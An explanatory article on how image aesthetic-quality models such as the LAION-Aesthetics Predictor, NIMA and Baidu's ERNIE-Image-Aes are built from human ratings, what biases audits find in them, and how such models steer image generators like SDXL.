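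A theme effect could matter a lot in AVA because the pictures' average scores are close together. *NIMA* (2017) notes that these averages are concentrated around 5.5, and that a model trained on them also typically predicts scores close to 5.5. If most pictures are within a point or so of each other, even a modest penalty for fearful themes would change many pictures' ranks.

Sorting pictures into two classes by average rating is also unreliable when the averages are close together. *A Survey on Image Aesthetic Assessment* describes a common split that labels pictures with averages above 5 positive and those below 5 negative. If individual votes have a standard deviation of 1.5, an average of 210 votes has a standard error of about 0.1. Pictures with averages of 4.95 and 5.05 then get opposite labels even though they are practically indistinguishable. Another split keeps only the top and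 bottom 10% of pictures, which leaves 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Its labels are cleaner, but the training set has no examples from the middle of the range.

### Predicting all the votes instead of the average

Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose half the raters give one picture a 5 and the other half give it a 6, while a second picture gets a 2 from half the raters and a 9 from the rest. Both pictures have a mean of 5.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 3.5 for the second.

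Training on the individual votes instead of the averages wouldn't help a model to tell the two apart if the loss were still the squared error. For a predicted score q, the average squared error over the votes is

variance of the votes + (mean vote − q)²

The variance doesn't depend on q, so the best prediction is still the mean.

Averaging ratings can push a quality model towards conventional pictures. Taylor and colleagues report that Murray and colleagues found that the pictures in AVA that voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional, for example in their use of photographic technique. Suppose half the voters give an unusual picture a 10, the highest possible score, and the rest give it a 3, while everyone gives a conventional picture a 7. The conventional picture has the higher mean, at 7 against 6.5. A generator steered towards a high mean could stop producing unusual pictures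 that many people love.

*NIMA* predicts the whole distribution of votes instead. For each picture, the model outputs the share of voters who would give each score from 1 to 10, as ten numbers that add up to 1. A perfect prediction for the mild picture would put 0.5 at 5 and 0.5 at 6, and for the divisive one 0.5 at 2 and 0.5 at 9. Multiplying each score by its share and adding the results still gives the mean, and the shares also give the spread.

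A good loss for such a model should account for the order of the scores. If everyone gave a picture a 5, predicting that everyone would give it a 6 is a smaller mistake than predicting that everyone would give it a 10. A loss that compares the share of votes for each of the ten scores separately treats these mistakes as equal, because both predictions put all the votes on the wrong score.

Cumulative shares, which give the share of votes at or below each score, solve the problem. The prediction of 6 is then wrong only at 5, while the prediction of 10 is wrong at every score from 5 to 9. *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction* (2017), which also predicts AVA's vote distributions, reports its results with a cumulative measure.

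Pictures as divisive as the invented one are probably rare in AVA. *NIMA*, citing Murray and colleagues, notes that votes closely follow a normal curve when a picture's mean score is between 2 and 8. Disagreement therefore usually shows up as a wider curve rather than two separate clusters of votes. The distribution also doesn't remove the theme effect or show who gave which score, information a personalised model would need.

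Most ways of steering a generator need a single number, so the developer still has to choose how to summarise the distribution. The mild and divisive pictures have the same mean, but the divisive one ranks higher by the share of votes at 8 or above, and the mild one ranks higher if the developer penalises disagreement. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which was trained partly on AVA, used only the means.

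### Testing the wording and the format

The LAION project says its predictor estimates how much people would say they like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. In her 2023 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman tested whether other questions and formats gave different results. She split each of two sets of 20 building images into two groups of ten, and about ten crowd workers judged each group in each version of the task.

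In a test of the question's wording, some workers rated how much they liked each image and others rated how aesthetic they found it. The average ratings didn't differ significantly for any of the 20 images. Ratings also didn't change significantly when workers answered twelve questions about qualities such as beauty, unity, variety and originality before rating how much they liked an image.

These tests could have detected only large effects. The standard deviation of an image's ratings averaged about 1.9, so with ten people in each group, a difference would have to be almost 2 points to count as significant. The wording could have shifted the average rating of some images by a full point without the tests detecting it.

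Two of the images Offerman picked out fit the pattern in AVA's fearful challenges. One showed a woman beside a building with bullet holes, in what looked like a war zone. It scored 1.2 points lower on average for liking than for aesthetic value. The other, a fairy-tale palace with a wedding in front of it, scored 1.4 points higher for liking. People may find a war photograph well made and still not like it. But these two images are weak evidence, because Offerman chose them from 20 after seeing the results. In a follow-up test, some workers rated their liking of what the image showed, and others rated their liking of the image as a whole. The results differed significantly for one image in 20, about what chance alone would produce.

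For the ranking test, workers dragged ten small images into order, then repeated this after another task. Only 6 of the 19 workers were clearly consistent with their first ranking. They also disagreed with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of agreement that is close to 1 when raters respond similarly, was 0.41 in one group and −0.82 in the other. For ratings of the same images, alpha was 0.78 and 0.85.

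Offerman suggests that ten images at once may be too many, and that workers may have left images where they were because the row was already in a random order. She also concludes that ranking and rating give different results, because the average ranks didn't correlate significantly with the average ratings. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation was about 0.2 across 20 images, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between roughly −0.3 and 0.6. Careless ranking would also weaken the correlation even if both formats measured the same preference. The experiment is better evidence against this interface than against ranking in general.

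Choosing between two images worked better. Workers judged all 45 pairs in their group of ten, and 95% of them passed a check that repeated one pair. Alpha was 0.82 and 0.92. Offerman converted each image's number of wins to a scale from 1 to 10. These scores differed significantly from the liking ratings for 6 of the 20 images, but the average over all images didn't differ, and she concludes the two formats are equally suitable.

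However, the average over all the images is not very informative here, because every worker distributes exactly 45 wins among ten images and so averages 4.5 wins per image whatever they like. The results for individual images are more informative, and 6 of 20 is more than chance would usually produce. Part of the difference may come from the format. A worker who would rate all ten images 6 or 7 can still choose consistently between them, which gives the images anywhere from 0 to 9 wins. Choices can therefore make images with similar ratings look very different in quality.

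### ERNIE-Image-Aes: one question and a tournament

Baidu collected choices on a larger scale for ERNIE-Image-Aes, the aesthetic model behind its generator ERNIE-Image. Annotators saw two images under a single line of text: "There is only one criterion: which one do you think looks more aesthetically pleasing?" This leaves each annotator to decide what makes an image pleasing. The team took the images from the generator's training collection and balanced them across categories such as AI-generated pictures, anime, product photos, professional photography, everyday snapshots and images with a lot of text.

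The team first considered Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Elo updates each image's score after every comparison, by more when the result is surprising. It uses the same formula as Bradley–Terry in different units, so a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of about 147 Elo points. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* found that Elo needed too many comparisons per image before the ranking stabilized.

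They chose a Swiss tournament instead, in which each round pairs images with similar results so far. Suppose eight images enter and the better one always wins. After the first round, four images have one win and four have none. The next two rounds pair images with equal records, so at the end one image has three wins, three have two, three have one, and one has none. This takes 12 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, because the tournament skips many pairs with an obvious winner. The resulting order is coarser, since three rounds don't separate the three images with two wins each.

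A tournament of eight masterpieces would produce the same numbers of images with three, two, one and no wins as a tournament of eight blurred snapshots. The results therefore rank an image against the others in its tournament, much as AVA votes rank an image against the others in its challenge. Results from two tournaments are comparable only if their images are about equally good overall. Balancing the categories makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

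Baidu also required annotators to pass an aesthetic calibration test, because the team found that sensitivity to aesthetics varied a lot between people and that training alone didn't reliably improve it. A test like this needs correct answers, so whoever chooses them partly decides whose taste the model will learn.

At first, several annotators worked on the same tournament, and the results were inconsistent because each applied a different standard. The team then had each annotator complete a separate tournament on an assigned set of images and combined the labels afterwards. This makes each set of labels more consistent, but the annotators' standards still differ, so if they judge different images, some differences between labels will reflect the annotator rather than the image.

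Baidu made ERNIE-Image-Aes by further training ArtiMuse, an existing aesthetic model with 8 billion parameters, on the new labels. The team tested it on ERIA-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 images. About 49% are photographs, 23% are illustrations or anime, and 11% are posters and other graphic design. The rest are mixed web images, film photography and a few product pictures. Annotators with backgrounds in fine art, design or photography placed the images in tiers from 1 to 10, using the same tournament method and calibration test.

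| Model | SRCC on ERIA-1K | PLCC on ERIA-1K |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| UniPercept | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| ERNIE-Image-Aes | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The comparison with ArtiMuse is the most useful because ERNIE-Image-Aes started from that model. Further training on Baidu's labels raised SRCC from 0.43 to 0.74, but this doesn't show that the new model is closer to what people in general like. As with KonIQ-10k, the test labels came from the same protocol and screening as the training labels, which gave ERNIE-Image-Aes an advantage over the other models. A benchmark with different raters would be a fairer test.

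Baidu's examples of the other models' mistakes raise the same issue. The team reports that ArtiMuse and UniPercept give especially high scores to black-and-white photographs, and treats this as a bias. That's reasonable if most people don't find those photographs particularly attractive, but some photographers may prefer them. A handful of selected images isn't enough to show whether the models learned a real preference or a shortcut.

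ERNIE-Image-Aes's preferences also affect the generator, because Baidu used its scores to decide which images appeared more often in training. It favored higher-scoring images and categories with higher scores overall.

### Scoring several qualities separately

A rubric divides the question into parts, and raters score each one. For AIGCIQA2023+, Wang and colleagues collected separate ratings for quality (including clarity and colour), authenticity (how natural the picture looks) and correspondence (how well it matches the prompt). Each picture received 28 ratings on each dimension, and the dataset keeps the three mean opinion scores separate.

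Rating authenticity and prompt match separately preserves differences that a single score would hide. In a dataset of images from six generators, Lafite's images matched their prompts better than Glide's but were much less authentic. A developer who combined the two ratings would have to decide how much authenticity to give up for a better match, and that decision could determine which generator ranked higher.

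Raters asked for separate scores may not judge the qualities separately. MUSIQ takes only the image as input, not the prompt. After it was trained on AIGCIQA2023+, its SRCC with the correspondence scores was still 0.74, compared with 0.84 for quality. Raters may have scored the match more generously when a picture looked good, or the generators that make cleaner pictures may also follow prompts better. Showing raters the same pictures with deliberately wrong prompts would help separate these explanations, because it would worsen the match without changing the pictures.

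*JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that annotators at the Chinese retailer JD used to select images for the later stages of training a generator. They scored each image 5, 4, 3 or 0 on three criteria with fixed weights: aesthetics (50%), information density (30%) and style purity (20%). Information density means how much varied content a generator could learn from the image, and an image of a single object on a plain background scores 0 on it.

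Suppose an annotator gives a beautiful photograph of a lone vase a 5 for aesthetics, a 0 for density and a 5 for style. A competent but ordinary photograph of a busy market gets 3, 5 and 4. With a simple weighted sum, the totals are

vase: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.5

market: 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8

The market wins, even though the annotator found the vase much more beautiful. If aesthetics counted for 70% and density for 10%, the vase would win by 4.5 to 3.4. Preferring the market may make sense when the aim is to find images with a lot to learn from. But if a developer trained a quality model on these totals and used it as a reward model, the generator could learn to fill its pictures with objects, even though no annotator had said that crowded pictures were more attractive.

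JD's quality checks influence the labels too. JD expects annotators to give a 4 or 5 to about 10–30% of images, a 3 to 30–50% and a 0 to 30–40%. These targets discourage inflated scores, but they can also make an image's score depend on the other images in its batch. About 5% of the images in each batch have known scores, and JD flags annotators for retraining if they get fewer than 90% of these right.

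Song and colleagues also describe training sessions to correct recurring problems, including scores that were too high for dark artistic photographs and too low for traditional art such as Chinese ink painting. Another session dealt with annotators who mistook deliberate blur for a technical fault. A similar disagreement between crowd workers and photographers stayed in KonIQ-10k's data, but JD's team decided the photographers were right and trained its annotators to follow their view.

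## How the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was built and what it favours

Baidu and JD tested their annotators and checked their work, but the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was built much more informally. Its maker, Christoph Schuhmann, is a German high school teacher who in 2021 founded LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the predictor's history from a blog post, public code and an unlisted video that they found through LAION's chat server. They report that Schuhmann built the model alone and made some of the main decisions by looking at the results and picking what he liked best.

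### Two versions

LAION trained version 1 on 5,000 rated images according to *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022), or 4,000 according to LAION's page on the resulting dataset. All of them came from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of AI-generated pictures, so version 1 learned from no photographs. LAION nevertheless used it to score billions of images from the web. It then released about 120 million images that scored above 7 and about 8 million that scored above 8, leaving out images that other models had flagged as probably watermarked or unsafe.

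Version 2 added two sets of ratings, AVA and LAION-Logos, and is the version developers usually mean by the name. Its scores aren't on the same scale as version 1's. Version 1 gave about 55 million of the English-captioned images a score above 7, while version 2 gave only 625,000 of them a score of 6.5 or more. Applying version 1's threshold of 7 to version 2's scores would leave almost no images.

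### What the predictor computes

Neither version works on the pixels directly. CLIP's encoder first turns the image into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and the predictor computes a score from that list. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* shows how version 2 does this. It scales the embedding to a length of 1 and passes it through five layers. Neural networks normally have a non-linear step between layers, but here the code disables those steps, and without them the five layers can do no more than one layer could. Take just two layers. The first turns the embedding e into Ae + a, and the second multiplies the result by B and adds b:

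B(Ae + a) + b = (BA)e + (Ba + b)

The result is again one matrix times e, plus a constant. The same holds for five layers, so the whole predictor reduces to

score = w · e + k

where w has one weight for each of the 768 numbers and k is a constant. Because every embedding has the same length, the score depends only on the angle between the image's embedding and one fixed direction, w. LAION offers a related tool for image search. It averages the embeddings of high-scoring images and adds that average to the embedding of a search query, which brings up more attractive results.

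The predictor's score is a linear function of CLIP's embedding, so two images that CLIP represents identically get the same score, however differently people would rate them. Because the function is linear, a feature also adds the same amount to the score in every context. If one direction in the embedding stood for a blurred background, the predictor would have to favour blur equally in portraits and in photographs of machinery, unless CLIP also represented the combination of blur and portrait separately.

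Schuhmann also tried non-linear versions, some of which had slightly lower errors on the ratings, but he chose the linear one because he found its ranking of LAION-5B's images the most visually appealing. There is a good argument for checking a model this way, since the ratings covered contest photographs, AI pictures and logos, and a small gain in accuracy on them might not carry over to the web images the predictor was meant to sort. But the check depended on one person's impression, and Schuhmann doesn't say which images he looked at or what counted as a good ranking.

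### The ratings and the people who gave them

Taylor and colleagues compiled the following figures for version 2's training data. The shares in the second row follow from the image counts.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of all training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Mean ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
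| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |
| Source of the images | Photography contests | AI image generators | LAION-5B |
| Raters | Members of DPChallenge | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The sizes may have differed slightly when Schuhmann trained the model, since his blog post gives only 15,000 images for LAION-Logos. He made this set to improve scores for images with text in them. Taylor and colleagues found just one sentence of documentation for it.

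The ratings also measure different things, because AVA's voters scored images relative to a contest theme, while the raters for the other two sets scored each image on its own.

John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, collected Simulacra Aesthetic Captions with a Discord chat bot. Users typed a prompt, received pictures and rated them. Biderman reports in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that the dataset has more than 238,000 pictures from over 40,000 prompts, with over 176,000 ratings, so many pictures have no rating. Pressman, writing as JD-P in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, explains that the bot enlarged its pictures with software that often ruined them, and that he used it because every other public tool he had tried was worse. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect faults from the enlargement.

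The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the Simulacra ratings, or about 3,000 each. Pressman warned that his raters were mostly developers and enthusiasts of open-source AI, and probably lived mainly in the United States and Europe. He expected their taste to lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy" and "esoteric". Anyone could have joined, but Caldas Vianna points out in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* that most people who find such a bot are already interested in synthetic images.

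The way Schuhmann combined the datasets increased these volunteers' influence. AVA has about 54 million votes, more than 99% of the individual ratings. But the predictor learns from one average per image, and Schuhmann included each dataset once because he liked those results best. If every image counted equally in the loss, one volunteer's rating of an AI picture had as much weight as the average of 210 votes on a photograph. The 50 volunteers would account for roughly 87% of the Simulacra labels, or about 30% of everything the predictor learned from.

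A single rating per image isn't a problem in itself, because with 146,372 images and only 769 numbers to fit, much of the random variation in the ratings cancels out. But any taste shared by the most active volunteers would still affect the predictor, because it pushes many labels in the same direction. The predictor's README, *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, defines the score as how much people like an image on average, although most of the Simulacra images were rated by only one person.

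AVA's votes come from many more people. In *Models All The Way Down*, an online investigation of LAION-5B, Buschek and Thorp examined the public list of DPChallenge's most active reviewers and found that the top 50 had together given more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who stated where they live, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most of the 50 appeared to be middle-aged photography enthusiasts from small American cities. Buschek and Thorp conclude that a handful of people have had an outsized influence on what generators treat as attractive. That is a fair description of the Simulacra ratings but an exaggeration for AVA, where the top 50 would account for only about 14% of the votes even if all 7.5 million reviews were votes in AVA. AVA's narrowness has more to do with its voters' shared background, since nearly all of them were hobby photographers on an English-language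 site.

### Filtering as a way of steering

Schuhmann used version 2 to score the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B with English captions and published six overlapping subsets.

| Lowest score in the subset | Images | Share of the English-captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
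| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

According to Schuhmann, the researchers behind Stable Diffusion V1 trained it on the subset with scores of at least 5. Buschek and Thorp describe this subset as data for fine-tuning, a later and usually shorter stage of training, and also link it to Midjourney. They call it the smallest subset, but it is almost a thousand times as large as the smallest one.

Filtering training images by score changes a generator in two ways. Subjects that score badly become rarer, so the generator has fewer examples to learn from. The look of each remaining subject also changes. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures captioned "a harbour", and the 25 that pass the filter are mostly sunsets. A generator trained on the filtered set learns that harbours usually come with a sunset, even though the filter never used the captions.

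A filter's effect on the mix of images depends on its threshold as well as on the quality model. Suppose the scores of two kinds of picture follow normal curves with averages of 4.6 and 4.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so that the curves mostly overlap. At a threshold of 5, about 25% of the first kind and 16% of the second pass, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. At 6.5, about 0.077% and 0.023% pass, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. The stricter threshold roughly doubles the ratio, even though the quality model's scores are the same in both cases.

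The threshold was a matter of judgement. For version 1, LAION's team looked at samples and decided that images scoring above 5 were good and that those below it were of limited use for training generators. Version 2's counts show no natural gap at 5. Lowering its threshold to 4.75 would have added another 339 million images.

Before applying the predictor, LAION had dropped pairs of images and captions whose CLIP similarity score fell below a threshold. Buschek and Thorp found that raising this threshold by just 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, about 16% of the dataset.

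Strict thresholds are harder to defend because the predictor may be less accurate for the most attractive images. The subset starting at 6.5, for example, consists entirely of extreme predictions. Offerman compared the predictor's scores with crowd workers' ratings of her building images and found partial agreement, with some of the clearest differences at the extremes. This is weak evidence because she had so few images, but it is what one would expect from a model trained on squared error, which tends to predict scores closer to the middle than the real ratings.

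Developers have nevertheless used that subset widely. Taylor and colleagues list projects that fine-tuned generators on it, tested new training methods with it or built further datasets from it. One project measured a generator's quality by the share of its pictures that the predictor scored above 6.5. Companies now publish little about their data, so it is hard to tell how far today's generators depend on the subset or the predictor. Stability AI described the data for a 2024 version of Stable Diffusion only as a mixture of synthetic and filtered public data.

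### Which captions pass the filter

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor by examining which images it scored 6.5 or more in three collections: the filtered LAION data, artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and paintings from the online encyclopedia WikiArt.

For the LAION data they compared captions, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a search term t and the set S of images that score at least 6.5,

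PMI(t, S) = log [P(t and S) / (P(t) × P(S))] = log [P(t given S) / P(t)]

Suppose a word appears in 2% of all captions and in 3% of the captions in S. The PMI is log(0.03/0.02), or 0.41 with natural logarithms. Images with that word in their captions are 1.5 times as likely as the average image to reach 6.5. A PMI of 0 means images with the word reach 6.5 as often as average, and a negative value means they do so less often.

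Among images that scored 6.5 or higher, captions mentioning women were over-represented, and those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also over-represented, while mentions of Jews and Muslims were under-represented. Images whose captions mentioned Asian or African people reached this score more often than those whose captions mentioned Latino, Caucasian or European people.

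These results describe the filtered dataset accurately, but it is harder to infer the predictor's preferences from them. The captions are alt texts, short descriptions in a web page's code that are meant for people who can't see the image. Buschek and Thorp show that website owners often write them for search engines instead. Many pictures of men have captions that don't mention a man, and a caption with the word "men" may belong to a picture of a shoe. The results on ethnicity have a similar problem. Taylor and colleagues point out that English captions rarely say that someone is white, so images captioned with the word "European" are a poor sample of the images that show Europeans.

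The source websites also change as scores rise. Shops, stock photo agencies and web hosts dominate the full set of images, which score at least 4.5. Among images that score at least 6.5, a much larger share comes from sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. The 25 most common sites supply 36% of the full set and 52% of the higher-scoring set. If photographers' sites have more portraits of women than shops do, the word "woman" could be over-represented because the predictor scores those photographers' lighting higher. Computing the PMI separately for each website would show how much of the over-representation remains. Scoring portraits of men and women taken by the same photographer in the same style would be a more direct test.

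Taylor and colleagues compared the top images with all images scoring at least 4.5, so the audit can't show which subjects the predictor had already removed with the lower-scoring half of the English-captioned images. Stable Diffusion V1 used a threshold of 5, where the same preferences probably had a weaker effect than at 6.5, as in the example with the two normal curves.

### Museum objects and paintings

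Museum records are more reliable than captions because curators note each work's origin and materials. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum. Only 177 (0.07%) reached 6.5, but that is more than twice the share of LAION's English-captioned images that did.

The table below shows part of their results by department.

| Department | Median score | Images at 6.5 or more | All images |
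|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 | 2,289 |
| Photographs | 5.41 | 15 | 6,685 |
| Drawings and Prints | 5.06 | 13 | 60,889 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 | 30,597 |
| The American Wing | 4.86 | 49 | 12,292 |
| Arms and Armor | 4.82 | 0 | 7,260 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 | 6,191 |
| Medieval Art | 4.70 | 0 | 6,887 |
| Egyptian Art | 4.65 | 0 | 13,269 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 | 13,054 |
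| Ancient West Asian Art | 4.41 | 0 | 6,093 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.30 | 0 | 30,011 |

Taylor and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, western taste. No work from the African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or West Asian collections scored 6.5 or higher. All 177 top images were by western or Japanese artists, and 55 were by two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige.

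The bottom of the table doesn't fit this reading well. Greek and Roman art is central to the western tradition, yet it has the lowest median, and none of its 30,011 images reached 6.5. Medieval Art and Arms and Armor, which hold many European works, have no top images either. Like the Egyptian and African collections, these departments hold mostly objects, such as vases, statues and weapons, so the predictor is scoring photographs of objects. Of the 177 top images, 176 are flat pictures: 72 oil paintings, 60 woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings and one tempera painting. The other is a piece of stained glass.

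Taylor and colleagues mention this as a partial explanation. The museum data can't show how much it explains, because culture and type of object are confounded, as sharpness and lighting were in the 100 invented portraits. The department of European Sculpture and Decorative Arts would have been the best check in the table, since it holds western objects. But its row is probably a copying error, because it repeats the median and number of images given for Modern and Contemporary Art, and the departments together fall about 37,000 images short of the stated total. Comparing paintings with paintings and statues with statues across cultures would separate the two explanations.

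Either explanation may lead to much the same result for a generator trained on the filtered images. If a region's art reaches the web mainly as photographs of carvings and pottery, a filter that gives low scores to photographed objects removes that art. The cause matters for repairing the predictor, because more raters from other countries might correct a cultural bias but wouldn't help much if they also preferred a landscape painting to a photograph of a pot on a grey background.

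WikiArt avoids the problem of objects because its 81,444 images are mostly paintings. Nearly all are by western artists from the 1850s to the 1950s, so the dataset shows which kinds of western painting the predictor favours.

| | Median score | Share at 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Genre** | | |
| Cityscape | 5.97 | 11.7% (539 of 4,602) |
| Portrait | 5.90 | 4.9% (693 of 14,112) |
| Landscape | 5.87 | 3.8% (505 of 13,358) |
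| Illustration | 5.36 | 0.6% (11 of 1,902) |
| Abstract painting | 4.94 | 0% (0 of 4,968) |
| **Style** | | |
| Realism | 5.87 | 5.9% (634 of 10,733) |
| Romanticism | 5.87 | 5.3% (371 of 7,019) |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 4.9% (646 of 13,060) |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 0.5% (12 of 2,235) |
| Pop art | 5.05 | 0.1% (2 of 1,483) |

Abstract art scores low in both halves of the table, and no abstract expressionist work reached 6.5. The high share for cityscapes may be mostly due to two artists, Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who both painted mainly Paris street scenes. Taylor and colleagues note that 208 of 214 paintings by Cortès and 168 of 170 by Blanchard reached 6.5. If all of these count as cityscapes, they make up 376 of the 539 cityscapes that reached 6.5, and only 3.9% of cityscapes by other artists did, about the same share as for landscapes. The predictor seems to strongly favour something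 in the two painters' work that may have little to do with cities in general.

A preference for attractive pictures of recognisable scenes and people fits the predictor's scores better than photorealism, which Taylor and colleagues suggest is a more accurate description of what it measures. Photorealism explains the low scores for cubism and abstract art, but not several other results. Photographs of Greek vases are completely photorealistic, yet they score lowest in the museum. Hokusai's prints, with their flat colours and dark outlines, are far from photorealistic and score very high. Impressionist paintings do about as well as realist ones. A preference for recognisable scenes and people also fits a small random sample that Taylor and colleagues inspected by eye. All 27 images with scores of at least 6.5 showed landscapes or nature, cities or people, while half of the 40 images below 5.5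 showed inanimate objects.

### Where the preferences might come from

Taylor and colleagues suggest that AVA may explain the preference for realism, since its contest photographs make up 60% of the training images. In the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, Baidu's team writes that the predictor gives disproportionately high scores to AI-generated images, anime and casual snapshots, and attributes this to training data from communities that make AI pictures. Their evidence is a few selected examples, and they were presenting a competing model. Their explanation doesn't account for the snapshots, which aren't AI-generated.

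Both explanations could be right, because the predictor learned from both datasets. But each matches a preference to a plausible source after the fact, and the training data included contest photographs, AI pictures and logos, so a source could be found for almost any preference. Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that an audit can't explain conclusively how a bias came about. They make a stronger claim that Schuhmann designed the predictor to his own taste. He did choose the model by eye, but the candidates had all learned from the same ratings, and nobody has measured how differently the rejected ones would have ranked the images.

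AI-generated images could have ended up with high scores in at least two other ways. The first is that Simulacra's volunteers may have rated more generously than AVA's voters. Suppose the volunteers gave pictures an average of 6 while the voters gave equally appealing photographs an average of 5.5. The predictor could then reduce its error by adding half a point to anything that CLIP represents as AI-generated, even if nobody preferred AI pictures to photographs. No one rated both kinds of image under the same instructions, so the labels can't rule this out.

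The second is a feedback loop. Stable Diffusion V1 was trained on images that the predictor had scored at 5 or more, so its pictures should tend to score higher than the average web image. If many of the AI pictures that Baidu tested came from generators with similarly filtered training data, that filtering may partly explain their high scores.

The predictor is only a linear model on top of CLIP, so retraining it without one of the three datasets would take little compute. Version 1, which was trained only on AI pictures, could also serve as a comparison. If it also ranked the museum's paintings far above the photographed objects, AVA couldn't be the only source of that preference, and CLIP, which both versions use, would become a more likely source.

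## Steering one generator with differently trained quality models

The audit of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor shows which existing images it scores highly. Developers also need to know how a quality model changes a generator's output. Abud and colleagues tested this by steering SDXL with 21 quality models, using either the gradient of the score or a small trained add-on called IQA-Adapter. They first posted the work in December 2024 and published an expanded version at the ICCV conference in 2025.

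### Gradient guidance

Gradient guidance needs no training. At each sampling step, the program decodes the current latent, z, into a picture, scores it, and corrects SDXL's noise prediction so that the next latent scores higher:

corrected noise = ε(z, prompt) − α · ω · ∇ log f(D(z))

Here ε(z, prompt) is SDXL's own prediction, D is the decoder and f is the quality model's score. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to z raises log f fastest. The strength α was 30 in the experiments, and ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 during sampling. Weak guidance at the start makes sense, because early latents decode to noisy pictures unlike those the quality model learned from. (Abud and colleagues print a plus sign before α. If the sampler subtracts the predicted noise, as is usual, the correction needs a minus sign to raise the score.)

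This method's weakness comes from how many numbers it can change at once. The latent of a 1024 × 1024 SDXL image contains 65,536 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by 0.1 in the right direction raises the score by only 0.00001. Changing all of them this way would raise the score by about 0.66. On a scale from 0 to 1, that could turn a poor score into an excellent one, even if the image looked no better to people or looked damaged.

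### An adapter that learns which images go with which scores

IQA-Adapter learns from existing images, each with a caption and a score. It uses the quality model only to supply the scores, not for its gradient.

Abud and colleagues first standardised the scores, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A small layer turns the score into two tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same format that SDXL uses for the words of a prompt. SDXL reads its prompt through cross-attention, in which each part of the image takes in information from the words most relevant to it. The adapter adds a parallel cross-attention for the score:

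output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V + λ · softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d) V′

Q comes from the image, K and V from the prompt, and K′ and V′ from the score. The softmax turns the match between a part of the image and each token into weights that add up to 1, and d is the length of the vectors being matched. The first term is SDXL's usual calculation, so setting λ to 0 restores the original generator. Raising λ gives the requested score more influence.

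Training uses the ordinary diffusion loss, but the network receives the score as well as the caption. SDXL's weights stay fixed and only the adapter changes. The score helps because noise hides fine detail. If sharp images usually have high TOPIQ scores, the adapter learns to predict fine detail under the noise when the score is high. When a user later asks for a high score, SDXL adds fine detail to the new image it generates.

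When the researchers put the score tokens in with the prompt's tokens instead of using separate attention for them, the correlation between the requested and resulting TOPIQ scores fell from 0.97 to 0.26.

They trained each adapter for 24,000 steps on CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned web images, and then for another 3,000 steps on about 170,000 LAION images that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor had scored above 6.5. To generate high-quality images, they gave the adapter the 99th percentile of the scores in its training data and set λ to 0.5.

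An optional step strengthens the effect by contrasting the requested score, q, with an opposite one, −δq:

predicted noise = ε(−δq) + g · [ε(q) − ε(−δq)]

With g = 7.5, the generator moves well past the prediction for the high score, in the direction away from the prediction for the low score. If q is 2 and δ is 0.3, the low score corresponds to images 0.6 standard deviations below average.

The adapter learns any difference between high-scoring and low-scoring training images, whatever the cause. Abud and colleagues found that it sometimes produced watermarks when they asked for a low aesthetic score, probably because the training data contained many watermarked stock photos with low scores. Suppose 20% of the low-scoring images have watermarks and 2% of the high-scoring ones do. The adapter would then learn to associate watermarks with low scores, even if the quality model gave those images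 low scores for their dull lighting and adding a watermark to a good picture would not change its score. Confounding can therefore occur in the adapter's training images as well as in the rated datasets.

### Higher scores and what people chose

The researchers measured improvement by generating each picture twice from the same prompt and seed, with and without steering, and averaging the relative change in score:

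gain = (steered score − original score) / original score

Adapters trained on one quality model's scores raised scores by an average of 7–9% across all the quality models, though the project page gives 4–6%. The score from the model used for training didn't rise much more than the others. With gradient guidance, by contrast, most of the other models' scores fell on PartiPrompts, a set of 1,600 test prompts.

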